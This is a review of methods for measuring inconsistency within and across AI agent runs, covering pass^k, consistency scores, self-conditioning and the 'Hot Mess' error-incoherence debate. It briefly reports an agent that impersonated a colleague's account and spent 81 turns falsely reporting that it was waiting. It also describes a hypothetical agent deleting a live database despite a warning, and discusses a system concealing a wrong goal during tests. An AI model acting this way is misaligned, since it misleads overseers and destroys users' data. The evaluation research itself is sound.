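# Measuring Inconsistency and Failure Within Long AI Agent Runs and Across Independent Runs

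## Runs, steps and the two kinds of inconsistency

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model works on a task by taking an action, reading the result and choosing its next action. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests and search the web. An agent can be inconsistent in two ways. It may respond differently to identical requests, booking the right flight today and the wrong one tomorrow. It may also start a long job correctly and, two hundred actions later, contradict something it established at the beginning. These two kinds of inconsistency need different tests, and an evaluator who runs only one test can miss the other problem.

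### What happens in a run

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model itself only produces text. Its context is the set of tokens (words and fragments of words) it receives each time it is called, which contain the instructions, the tool descriptions and the history of the work so far. The model has no information beyond this context and what it learned in training.

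Something has to assemble that context and turn the model's text into real actions. The harness does this. It is the software around the model that builds the context, calls the tools and records what happens. *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a harness consists of three procedures: C builds the context, U carries out the action, and T decides when to stop. Write s for the state of everything at a given moment (history, files, plan, environment, remaining budget). Until T calls a halt, the harness repeats

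$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

C turns the state into a context c, which is the model's only input. The model π samples an action a based on c, and U executes it, producing an observation o and a new state. Both the model's choice of action and the environment's response can be random, so two runs can diverge even from the same starting point. An agent is therefore a model together with a harness, and the same model in a different harness is a different agent.

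A step is one pass through the loop, consisting of one action and the observation that follows it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a run as a chain of steps for the common case where the harness only adds to the context. In that case, whatever the agent wrote at step 3 is still part of its input at step 200.

A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from a defined starting state to a defined stop. Other writers call it a trial, attempt, episode or rollout, and call its record a transcript, trace or trajectory. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a run begins at the benchmark's reset and ends when the agent succeeds, fails for good, or uses up its allowance of interactions. The agent cannot go back to an intermediate state to try another branch.

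A reset restores the agent's context, its environment or both to a specified state. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) asks evaluators to wipe the environment and set it up again for every run, with a fresh file system or database. Clearing only the conversation would not be enough, because files the agent created would remain on disk. *VRL-Bench* restores the environment but lets the agent keep notes on its earlier failures, because the benchmark measures learning from failure. By contrast, Anthropic has built harnesses that clear the context in the middle of a job and leave the agent a handoff document so it can continue the work. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that every run "started fresh" unless it specifies what the harness restored. Anything the reset misses creates carry-over, an effect of one run on another.

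It can also be unclear how a run ended. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of a public collection of failed runs. In 26 of the 58 runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection labels most of these failures as the fault of one of the other agents. Anyone who reads only the final answers will mistake a software crash for bad judgement by the agent.

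### Two designs for two kinds of inconsistency

In a repeated-run design, the evaluator starts the agent afresh many times on the same task and compares the runs to measure cross-run inconsistency, which is any difference in behaviour or outcome between runs that start from the same state. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists its forms as different tools, contradictory outputs and divergent strategies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistency in outcome (the agent succeeds every time or fails every time), trajectory (it takes similar actions in a similar order) and resources (it uses similar amounts of money and time).

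The argument for repeating runs is that an average success rate hides how an agent fails. An agent that succeeds half the time may solve half of the tasks every time and the others never, in which case its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Or it may solve every task on half of the attempts, which makes it unreliable on all of them. Only repeated runs can distinguish these cases, which is also the reason for scores such as pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. Repetition requires many runs, even for a small set of tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 programming tasks, for a total of 1,000 runs.

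In a tracking design, the evaluator measures behaviour at many points within each run to detect within-run inconsistency, which is change or contradiction in behaviour during one run that the task does not call for. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied this design to a recorded programming session of 1,242 user turns. They copied the session's context at 12 points and asked a model the same 25 questions on each copy, such as which programming language it likes best. They then discarded the copies so that no question could influence what came later. As a control, they asked the same questions after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler. A second model scored every reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the reserved tone of an assistant. On the five questions about coding, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

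When Ding and colleagues extended the measurement to 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Comparing later points only with earlier ones would have shown almost no change; the shift was visible only in the comparison with filler. Its size remains unclear, because the average shift was positive with some of the five families of judge models and negative with others. The common term "agent drift", which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains as an agent's progressive deviation from its original behaviour, fits this pattern badly. Within-run inconsistency can be gradual, but it can also be a jump in the first few steps.

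Published terms can be misleading here. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports "within-task consistency", which compares repeated attempts at the same task. It is therefore a cross-run measure, although the name suggests consistency within a single run.

### The refund example

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and an evaluator asks its support agent about the refund period at ten points in each of four runs. The example is invented and the numbers are cleaner than real ones would be. Two agents, P and Q, give these answers:

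| Agent and run | Points 1–5 | Points 6–10 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, run 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 10 of 10 |
| P, run 2 | 30 days | 30 days | 10 of 10 |
| P, run 3 | 14 days | 14 days | 0 of 10 |
| P, run 4 | 14 days | 14 days | 0 of 10 |
| Q, each of runs 1 to 4 | 30 days | 14 days | 5 of 10 |

Both agents are right in 20 of 40 answers, so an accuracy score cannot tell them apart.

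Now suppose the evaluator asks only once per run, at the start, to save money. P answers 30, 30, 14 and 14, which is wrong in two of the four runs. Q answers 30 every time, which is always right. If the evaluator asks only at the end of each run instead, P is still wrong twice, but Q is wrong in all four runs. Q's answers agree perfectly across runs in both versions of the test, though they are right in the first and wrong in the second, and neither version shows that Q changes its answer during a run.

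If the evaluator instead follows a single run from beginning to end, Q's switch between the fifth and sixth questions is obvious. P gives ten identical answers, so it looks perfectly consistent. P also looks flawless in run 1 and hopeless in run 3, but neither run shows that another would have gone differently.

We can quantify this by counting the pairs of answers that agree. Within any one run of P, all pairs agree. At any one point, the four runs of P form six pairs, and only two of those agree (run 1 with run 2, run 3 with run 4). For Q, all pairs of runs agree at every point, but only 20 of the 45 pairs of answers within a run do. Neither figure can be worked out from the other, so an evaluator needs to ask several questions in each of several runs to get both.

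The two patterns also affect different customers. With P, whether a customer gets the right answer depends on which conversation they are in. With Q, it depends on when they ask, because every early answer is right and every late one is wrong.

Asking the same question ten times in one conversation can affect the later answers. The earlier answers stay in the context, where the agent can copy them, or the repetition may prompt it to check again. Ding and colleagues used throwaway copies to avoid both effects.

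Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the refund test in *PICon*. They interviewed persona agents, which are models set up to play a particular person in place of a human survey participant. They asked each agent ten questions about basics such as year of birth and number of children, then 40 further questions, then the first ten again. They also asked the ten questions in a new session, without the earlier conversation. One group of personas, Twin 2K 500, matched its own earlier answers 95% of the time within a session but only 79% of the time between sessions, so it leans towards P. Another, OpenCharacter, matched 14% within a session and 59% between sessions, so it leans towards Q. The evidence is thin, with ten personas per group and wide variation among them. OpenCharacter also often gave irrelevant replies, and some of its low score may reflect that more than real changes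 of story. Still, one group was more consistent within sessions and the other between sessions, as in the invented case.

### Inconsistency, error and justified change

An agent that wrongly answers "14 days" at all forty points has no inconsistency of either kind. Real agents also make consistent errors. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) sorted 50 programming tasks for each of several models by whether repeated runs agreed and whether the result was correct. Llama 4 failed consistently on 33 tasks and GPT-5 on 19, and repeated runs of these tasks tended to produce the same wrong fix. On seven tasks, at least three models failed consistently, which suggests that the wording of those tasks leads models to misread them in one particular way.

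Failing runs are not always so alike. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared pairs of runs on simulated customer-service tasks. One of its agreement scores was 0.95 for pairs in which both runs succeeded and 0.40 for pairs in which both failed. According to the paper, even 0.40 is higher than would be expected if failures were random. How often an agent repeats the same mistake probably depends heavily on the kind of task, but in any case, agreement between runs does not show that they are correct.

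A good agent should sometimes change its answer or plan during a run. Say the support agent first answers "14 days", then opens the policy page and corrects itself to 30. An evaluator who only counts contradictions will mark the agent down for fixing its mistake. An agent may also need to change its answer when a customer mentions halfway through that she bought the item under a different policy, or drop its programming plan after a test fails. The definition of within-run inconsistency excludes all of these changes because the task calls for them. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of long conversations, includes this exception in its rules. A model should keep its tone unless the user prompts a switch, and a reversed preference counts against the model when nothing in the conversation explains the reversal.

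Evaluators also disagree about which behaviour has to stay constant. Kim and colleagues count only contradictions in what a persona asserts, such as its age or job. They leave out speaking style and preferences, arguing that real people vary in tone and hold attitudes that seem to conflict. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, set out to measure tone and stated preferences. Both choices are reasonable, since a stand-in for a survey participant and a programming assistant have different jobs, but a score from one evaluation doesn't measure the behaviour the other tests.

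Finding that runs differ does not establish whether the difference is harmful, since two runs may fix the same bug in different ways and both be correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not foresee. Rabanser and colleagues include trajectory in their consistency score because varying paths make an agent harder to audit, but they accept that users may want to leave it out for open-ended creative work.

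### What makes a run long

The phrase "late in a run" needs a unit, because a run's length can be measured in steps, tokens, clock time or sessions. These measures do not grow in proportion, so the halfway point in steps may be far from the halfway point in tokens or hours. The recorded session in *ContextEcho* had 1,242 user turns but 9,643 agent steps, nearly eight steps per turn. Wang and colleagues contrast Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which runs pass 20 million tokens of fairly simple decisions, with RE-Bench, which sets time budgets of up to eight hours. A run can also continue past the limit on context size if the harness uses compaction (replacing older material with a summary) or has the agent keep notes in a file. Anthropic describes an agent that played Pokémon for thousands of game steps by reading its own notes after each context reset.

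The length of a run is also a poor measure of how much the agent got done. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the only changes it made to its environment were the two that caused the damage, renaming the account and sending the message to the wrong person.

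That run was long because the agent was waiting, and it was waiting because it had already gone wrong. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If failed runs are longer on average than successful ones, comparing the averages cannot show whether the length caused the failures or resulted from them.

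## Inconsistency across independent runs

An evaluator with several runs of the same task can compare whether each run succeeded and what the agent did along the way. Success is easier to score, so most published figures are based on it.

### Succeeding once, at least once or every time

Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds on a particular task when it starts afresh. If no run affects another, then

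$$\mathrm{pass@}1 = p \qquad\quad \mathrm{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\quad \mathrm{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. A benchmark reports the average of each over its tasks. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Which one matters depends on whether failed runs can be discarded. A programmer with a good test suite can let an agent try ten times and keep an attempt that passes, so she cares about pass@10. A customer who wants a refund gets one conversation, and the shop wants every such conversation to go well, so it cares about pass^k.

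Nobody knows the true p, so an evaluator has to estimate these scores from n runs, of which c succeeded. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, but it comes out too high on average. It amounts to drawing k runs at random and putting each one back before the next draw, and a run that comes up twice always agrees with itself. The usual remedy is to count only groups of k different runs, and to work out what fraction of them contain nothing but successes (or, for pass@k, nothing but failures):

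$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\quad \widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Two agents can have the same pass@1 but different pass^2, the share of pairs of runs on the same task in which both runs succeed. In this example, agents A and B each attempt every task eight times. Agent A succeeds in four of its eight runs on every task, while agent B succeeds in all eight runs on half of the tasks and in none on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. Eight runs form 28 pairs, and both runs succeed in only 6 of A's pairs on each task, so A's pass^2 is 6/28, or 0.21. B's pass^2 is 0.50, because all of its pairs succeed on half of the tasks.

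| k | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A is the better agent if somebody can pick out the successes, and B is better if nobody can.

A's pass^2 differs from the 0.25 expected for two tosses of a fair coin because A succeeded exactly four times in eight on every task. Eight tosses of a fair coin give exactly four heads only 27% of the time. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would succeed six times on some tasks and twice on others, and its pass^2 estimates would average 0.25.

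Pass@k comes from research on code generation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work where each failure reaches a customer. The benchmark simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. One model plays the customer, the agent talks to it and edits a database, and a program checks that the database ends up in the one correct state and that the customer got the necessary information. The best agent then available, which used GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of retail runs, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

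Those figures are now out of date, but the gap between them still shows that the retail tasks varied in difficulty for the agent. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2%. A figure near 25% means that it solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Differences between tasks therefore affect the whole pass^k curve, which matters when using the curve as evidence about the hazard within a run.

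The simulated customer also varies between runs. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer. Some runs may therefore have failed because the customer worded the request differently. Pass^k on τ-bench doesn't distinguish these failures from those caused by the agent behaving differently on identical input, although both would matter to a shop.

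Mistakes in a benchmark can look like consistent failure by the agent, because even a competent agent fails every time if the answer key is wrong. To find such mistakes, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and checked the tasks with few or no successes. The airline tasks still contained many errors, and Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 after another group found flaws in them.

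### Putting a number on disagreement

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is the fraction of runs that succeed on a task, that task contributes (2r − 1)², and the score is the average contribution over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it solves half the time contributes 0. Agent B therefore scores 1 and agent A scores 0. The scale is strict, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores only 0.64.

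Using few runs inflates this score. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. Outcome consistency was low for all 15. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed a choice, which leaves only sources of variation such as arithmetic rounding and server load. Agents that run at a higher temperature may well be less consistent than these results suggest.

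Below 100% accuracy, two agents with the same success rate can differ as much as A and B, so consistency needs its own measure. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the problem would disappear at 100% accuracy, because a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks.

Another common statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in outcomes that lies between tasks. The rest lies between runs of the same task. With m for pass@1 and q for pass^2, the intraclass correlation for pass/fail outcomes is

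$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{q-m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

It equals 1 for agent B, whose outcomes depend entirely on the task, and 0 for a coin-flip agent. It is negative for agent A (−0.14) because A's results are more regular than chance would produce. Outcome consistency depends only on the same two quantities. Two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2(m − q), and outcome consistency, measured with enough runs, equals 1 − 4(m − q). Readers can therefore calculate the other two measures from published pass@1 and pass^2 scores.

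The intraclass correlation is useful for deciding whether to spend a budget on repeat runs or new tasks. If it is near 1, a second run of a task adds almost no information about the average success rate, and the money is better spent on new tasks. With 100 tasks and eight runs of each, the 800 runs estimate that rate as precisely as single runs of 800 different tasks when the correlation is 0, about 178 when it is 0.5, and 100 when it is 1.

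The intraclass correlation is less useful as a grade for an agent. It is 0 for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task and also for one that succeeds 50% of the time on every task, because neither agent's success rate varies between tasks. The value also depends on the choice of tasks, so adding a few impossible ones will raise it without any change in the agent.

Statisticians call the variation between runs of the same task "within-task variance". Despite the word "within", this measure compares separate runs, as do "within-task" and "within-query" consistency in papers on agents.

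### Comparing what the agent did

Two successful runs can still differ in their actions. Rabanser and colleagues measure how similar the actions are with two scores. The distributional score compares only how often each type of action occurs in each run. The sequence score also depends on order. It is calculated by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one list of actions into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, one run might look up the order, look up the customer and issue a refund, while another does the same but looks up the customer first. Both runs contain the same actions, so the distributional score is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two substitutions across three actions, so the sequence score is only 0.33.

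Across the 15 models Rabanser and colleagues tested, the distributional score was clearly higher than the sequence score, which means that agents chose much the same actions each time but in a different order. Their resource use also varied, particularly on GAIA. The researchers measure this variation by dividing the standard deviation of resource use by its mean. They count only successful runs, because a failed run may use few or many resources for reasons specific to the failure.

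An agent can also call the same tool with different arguments, for example by searching a mailbox for "March invoice" in one run and "invoices" in the next. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, while the arguments had an overlap of 0.69. The real gap may be smaller, because the argument score also counts some differences in order. When two runs call different tools at the same step, the argument score for that step is normally 0.

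The arguments vary much more between runs when the user's request is vague. They overlapped by 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and by 0.72 on the others. The six models did not differ significantly on this measure, so rewriting a vague request may improve consistency more than switching models.

Yagubyan also checked whether either kind of variation is associated with failure. When tool order was stable (a similarity of at least 0.90), 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% otherwise. Agreement in the arguments was not significantly associated with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless.

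That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to tasks where the arguments have to be exact. Unlike the wording of a search query, the amount of a payment can't vary without causing an error. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures of their GPT-4o agent, 55% involved wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer. The agent typically picked the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as choosing the wrong lamp in an exchange.

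Yagubyan found that 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two tool calls, and recommends monitoring those calls. Yet even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so there was little room for runs to diverge later. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, the timing varied greatly between models. Runs of Llama 3.1 70B had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Agreement at that step predicted whether the final answer would be right no better than guessing for GPT-5 and Llama, and only slightly better for Claude and the fourth model tested.

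### Whether agreement predicts correctness

If runs that agree are usually right, an evaluator can spot likely failures without knowing the correct answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tests this with 8,000 runs, in which four models answered each of 200 questions ten times. The questions come from HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from two of ten paragraphs. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82–87% on questions where the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, but only 41–65% where they followed four or more.

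Difficulty explains much of this gap, because hard questions make agents less consistent and less accurate. Among the 132 easiest questions, the gap shrank to 17 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and it vanished for Claude. Claude got over 90% of the easy questions right whether or not its runs agreed, so there was little room for a gap. This ceiling effect will probably appear whenever a strong model is given easy tasks, so agreement between runs is least informative about the agents that companies most want to deploy.

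With a finer correction for difficulty, the number of different sequences had a clear negative correlation with accuracy for Gemini (−0.49), a weak one for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each), and none for Claude (0.01). This method may overcorrect slightly, because it estimates difficulty from the results of all four models, including the one being examined.

Comparing runs also fails to reveal an error when a model makes the same mistake every time. Each model was consistent but wrong on 5.5–10% of the questions. On the 36 hardest questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the automatic scorer marked 52 of those wrong. About 30% of the 52 were actually right, but the scorer had rejected them over differences such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

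These repeated errors limit the benefit of extra runs. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked much better for three of the models, raising their accuracy to 87–88%, but it left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. The same rule added barely one point for Gemini, even though Gemini showed the largest gap between consistent and inconsistent behaviour. Agreement in the final answer is evidently a different signal from agreement in the actions.

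Disagreement between runs identifies a model's wrong answers better than the model's own confidence ratings do. When a question the model got wrong was paired with one it got right, disagreement picked out the wrong one 65–74% of the time across the three models compared. Confidence ratings did so 48–55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Repetition also matters for comparing models. A benchmark that sampled one run per question would have ranked the four models differently from the full data 29% of the time. The top two models were only 2 points apart, as were the bottom two, so this figure would be lower for models that differ more in ability.

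An evaluator should also check that the sampling settings allow the model's outputs to vary. At first, Gemini produced identical sequences in over 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, because the provider's interface did not fully apply the temperature unless the user also changed a second sampling setting. After the fix, Gemini was less consistent than Claude or GPT-5. With only ten runs, the true rate of agreement on a question could differ from the observed rate by as much as 0.43, according to the paper's worst-case bound.

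### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated samples to address a question about AI safety. When AI systems fail, do they consistently pursue the wrong goal, or do they behave erratically? They split a model's error on a question into two parts,

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

where bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. They call variance as a share of error, with both summed over all questions, "error-incoherence". At 0 the model makes the same errors every time, and at 1 its errors are pure scatter.

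If an agent passes a single pass/fail test with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, of which p(1 − p) is variance, so variance's share of the error is p. Over many tests, the share is (m − q)/(1 − m), where m is pass@1 and q is pass^2, as before. This gives 0 for agent B, 0.5 for a coin-flip agent, and 0.99 for an agent that passes every test 99% of the time.

Hägele and colleagues applied this to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), questions about how an AI would act in safety-relevant situations, and SWE-bench, where agents repair real software and unit tests check the result. They used a different formula for multiple choice, but report that several versions gave similar patterns. On GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples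 in the prompt also differed between samples, so the samples did not start from the same state and some of the variance may reflect sensitivity to the prompt.

Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that errors become more incoherent as runs get longer. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Since those questions are also harder, they split each question's samples at the median length. The longer half still had more incoherent errors, although its accuracy was about the same. Shorter runs tended to fail the same unit tests repeatedly, while longer runs failed different ones each time.

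This doesn't show that length causes the scatter. A run may be long because it went wrong in some unusual way. The longer half may also be more mixed if it includes a few very long runs. When Hägele and colleagues lengthened the reasoning by giving models a larger budget for it, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas it should have risen if length itself were the cause.

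The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. In a separate experiment with small models trained to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. That fits the small gains from majority voting on HotpotQA, where many errors repeated.

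### What critics say about the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique that appeared soon after the paper, objects that variance can make up a large share of a model's error even when the error is tiny. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is almost always right even though nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has a variance share of 0, the best possible score.

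This is arithmetically correct, as the agent with a 99% pass rate shows. Hägele and colleagues deliberately chose a ratio so they could compare the kind of error between models with different error rates. That is a legitimate aim, but the ratio doesn't measure how erratic a model is overall, so readers also need to see the total error.

The critique's second complaint is that "incoherence" suggests something the experiments did not measure. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or works against its own aims. The refund agents P and Q show how much this can differ from variance between runs. P gives the same answer throughout each conversation, but that answer is right in two runs and wrong in two, so half of its error is variance. Q contradicts itself in every conversation, but in the same way each time, so its error-incoherence is 0 if an evaluator asks only at the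 end.

The paper's authors concede much of this in a reply posted on their behalf in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. They agree that the word "incoherence" caused confusion and suggest "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They distinguish this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one transcript resemble each other, neither of which the paper studied. They also accept that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and promise a revision. The current paper mostly uses "error-incoherence", and the current blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls its relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent". Both still present the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

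That inference has some merit. As one commenter argues, a highly capable system with a fixed wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, so scattered errors are some evidence against such a goal. The critic replies that a system hiding its goal would behave well during the test, and its few remaining errors could be as scattered as any other system's. The experiments can't settle this because they measured bias relative to known targets, such as correct answers and unit tests. They show how models fail at tasks they are attempting, which is weak evidence about goals they might be concealing.

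The main finding doesn't trivially follow from models making more mistakes on complex tasks, a possibility another commenter raises. More mistakes can raise or lower error-incoherence, because a mistake counts as variance only if the model sometimes avoids it. For example, an agent that fails a test at random 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, which drops to 0.4 if its failure rate rises to 60%.

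A more serious limitation is that variance lumps together failures with different causes. Suppose an agent deletes a live database in 6 of 30 runs. In some of the six, it may have read a warning early on and lost track of it hundreds of steps later. In others, it may never have opened the file with the warning, or it may have read the warning just before the deletion and gone ahead anyway. All six failures add to the variance in the same way but need different remedies. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate mechanisms, and comparing final outcomes could not have revealed them. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator would have to look inside the runs, for example by repeating the warning just before the deletion and checking whether the agent still goes through with it.

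## Inconsistency and failure within a run

A long run can go wrong in at least five ways, and each needs its own measurement. The agent's accuracy may fall even though the steps get no harder. It may contradict itself, lose track of an early instruction or goal, or repeat an action without learning anything new. It may also make an early mistake that shows up in its results only much later. Harmless behavior can resemble any of these failures.

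| Failure | How to measure it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Falling accuracy | Score equally hard steps at many points in the run | The later steps are harder |
| Self-contradiction | Ask the same question again, or compare claims in the record | The agent corrected itself or learned something new |
| Lost instruction or goal | Check compliance repeatedly, starting while the agent still complies | The user changed the goal, or the agent is pursuing a necessary subgoal |
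| Loop | Search for repeated calls that return the same result | The agent is waiting for a slow job, or retesting after an edit |
| Early error, late symptom | Trace a wrong result back to the first mistake behind it | The agent repaired the early mistake and later made an unrelated one |

### Accuracy on equally hard steps

Many real tasks get harder as they go on, so a drop in accuracy late in a run may only reflect harder steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided this problem with a task in which every step is alike. They gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and a complete plan, so it could fail only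 in carrying out the plan.

The researchers scored the answers in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates the total it last reported, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the total is 40, the next word is worth 7, and the model answers 48, that turn is wrong. If the following word is worth −3 and the model answers 45, that turn is right because 48 − 3 = 45, although the true total is 44.

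Only turn accuracy can show that a model is getting worse. Task accuracy falls even if the model is as good on turn 100 as on turn 1, because every turn is another chance to slip. If each turn succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never recovers from a mistake, then task accuracy reaches a level s after about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

turns. A model that gets 99% of turns right would drop to a task accuracy of 50% after 69 turns without deteriorating at all.

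Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Turn accuracy also fell, so the models got worse at the steps even though their difficulty stayed constant. The models had little trouble when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, even over many turns. Accuracy declined when they also had to keep a running total.

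### Self-conditioning

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the past answers are correct, a drop since turn 1 must come from length. Errors are responsible if accuracy falls as the share of wrong answers rises while the length stays the same. Sinha and colleagues set the error rate, so the result can't be explained by some runs being harder than others.

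Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate both as runs grew longer and as the history contained more errors. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. These models still became less accurate as the researchers added errors. This effect, in which an agent's earlier errors make further errors more likely, is called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a history full of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another.

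Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models trained to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Two possible reasons are that their training rewards solving the task over continuing the text, and that the context leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Prompting models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up its context sooner, and Qwen3 often made new mistakes while checking.

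Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. GPT-5 could add up the values of 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could add up no more than six. This measures a different ability, because in a single reply the model has no earlier answers of its own to condition on.

Another remedy was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. A smaller window both removes old mistakes and shortens the context, so we can't tell from this result alone which change helped. The method works on this task only because the next total depends on just the last total and the new word. An agent that has to obey a warning it read at step 3 would lose the warning along with its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues restrict the method to tasks that need no distant history.

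It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that doesn't know how to solve a problem may repeat a mistake regardless of what is in its history, so these percentages are weak evidence of self-conditioning.

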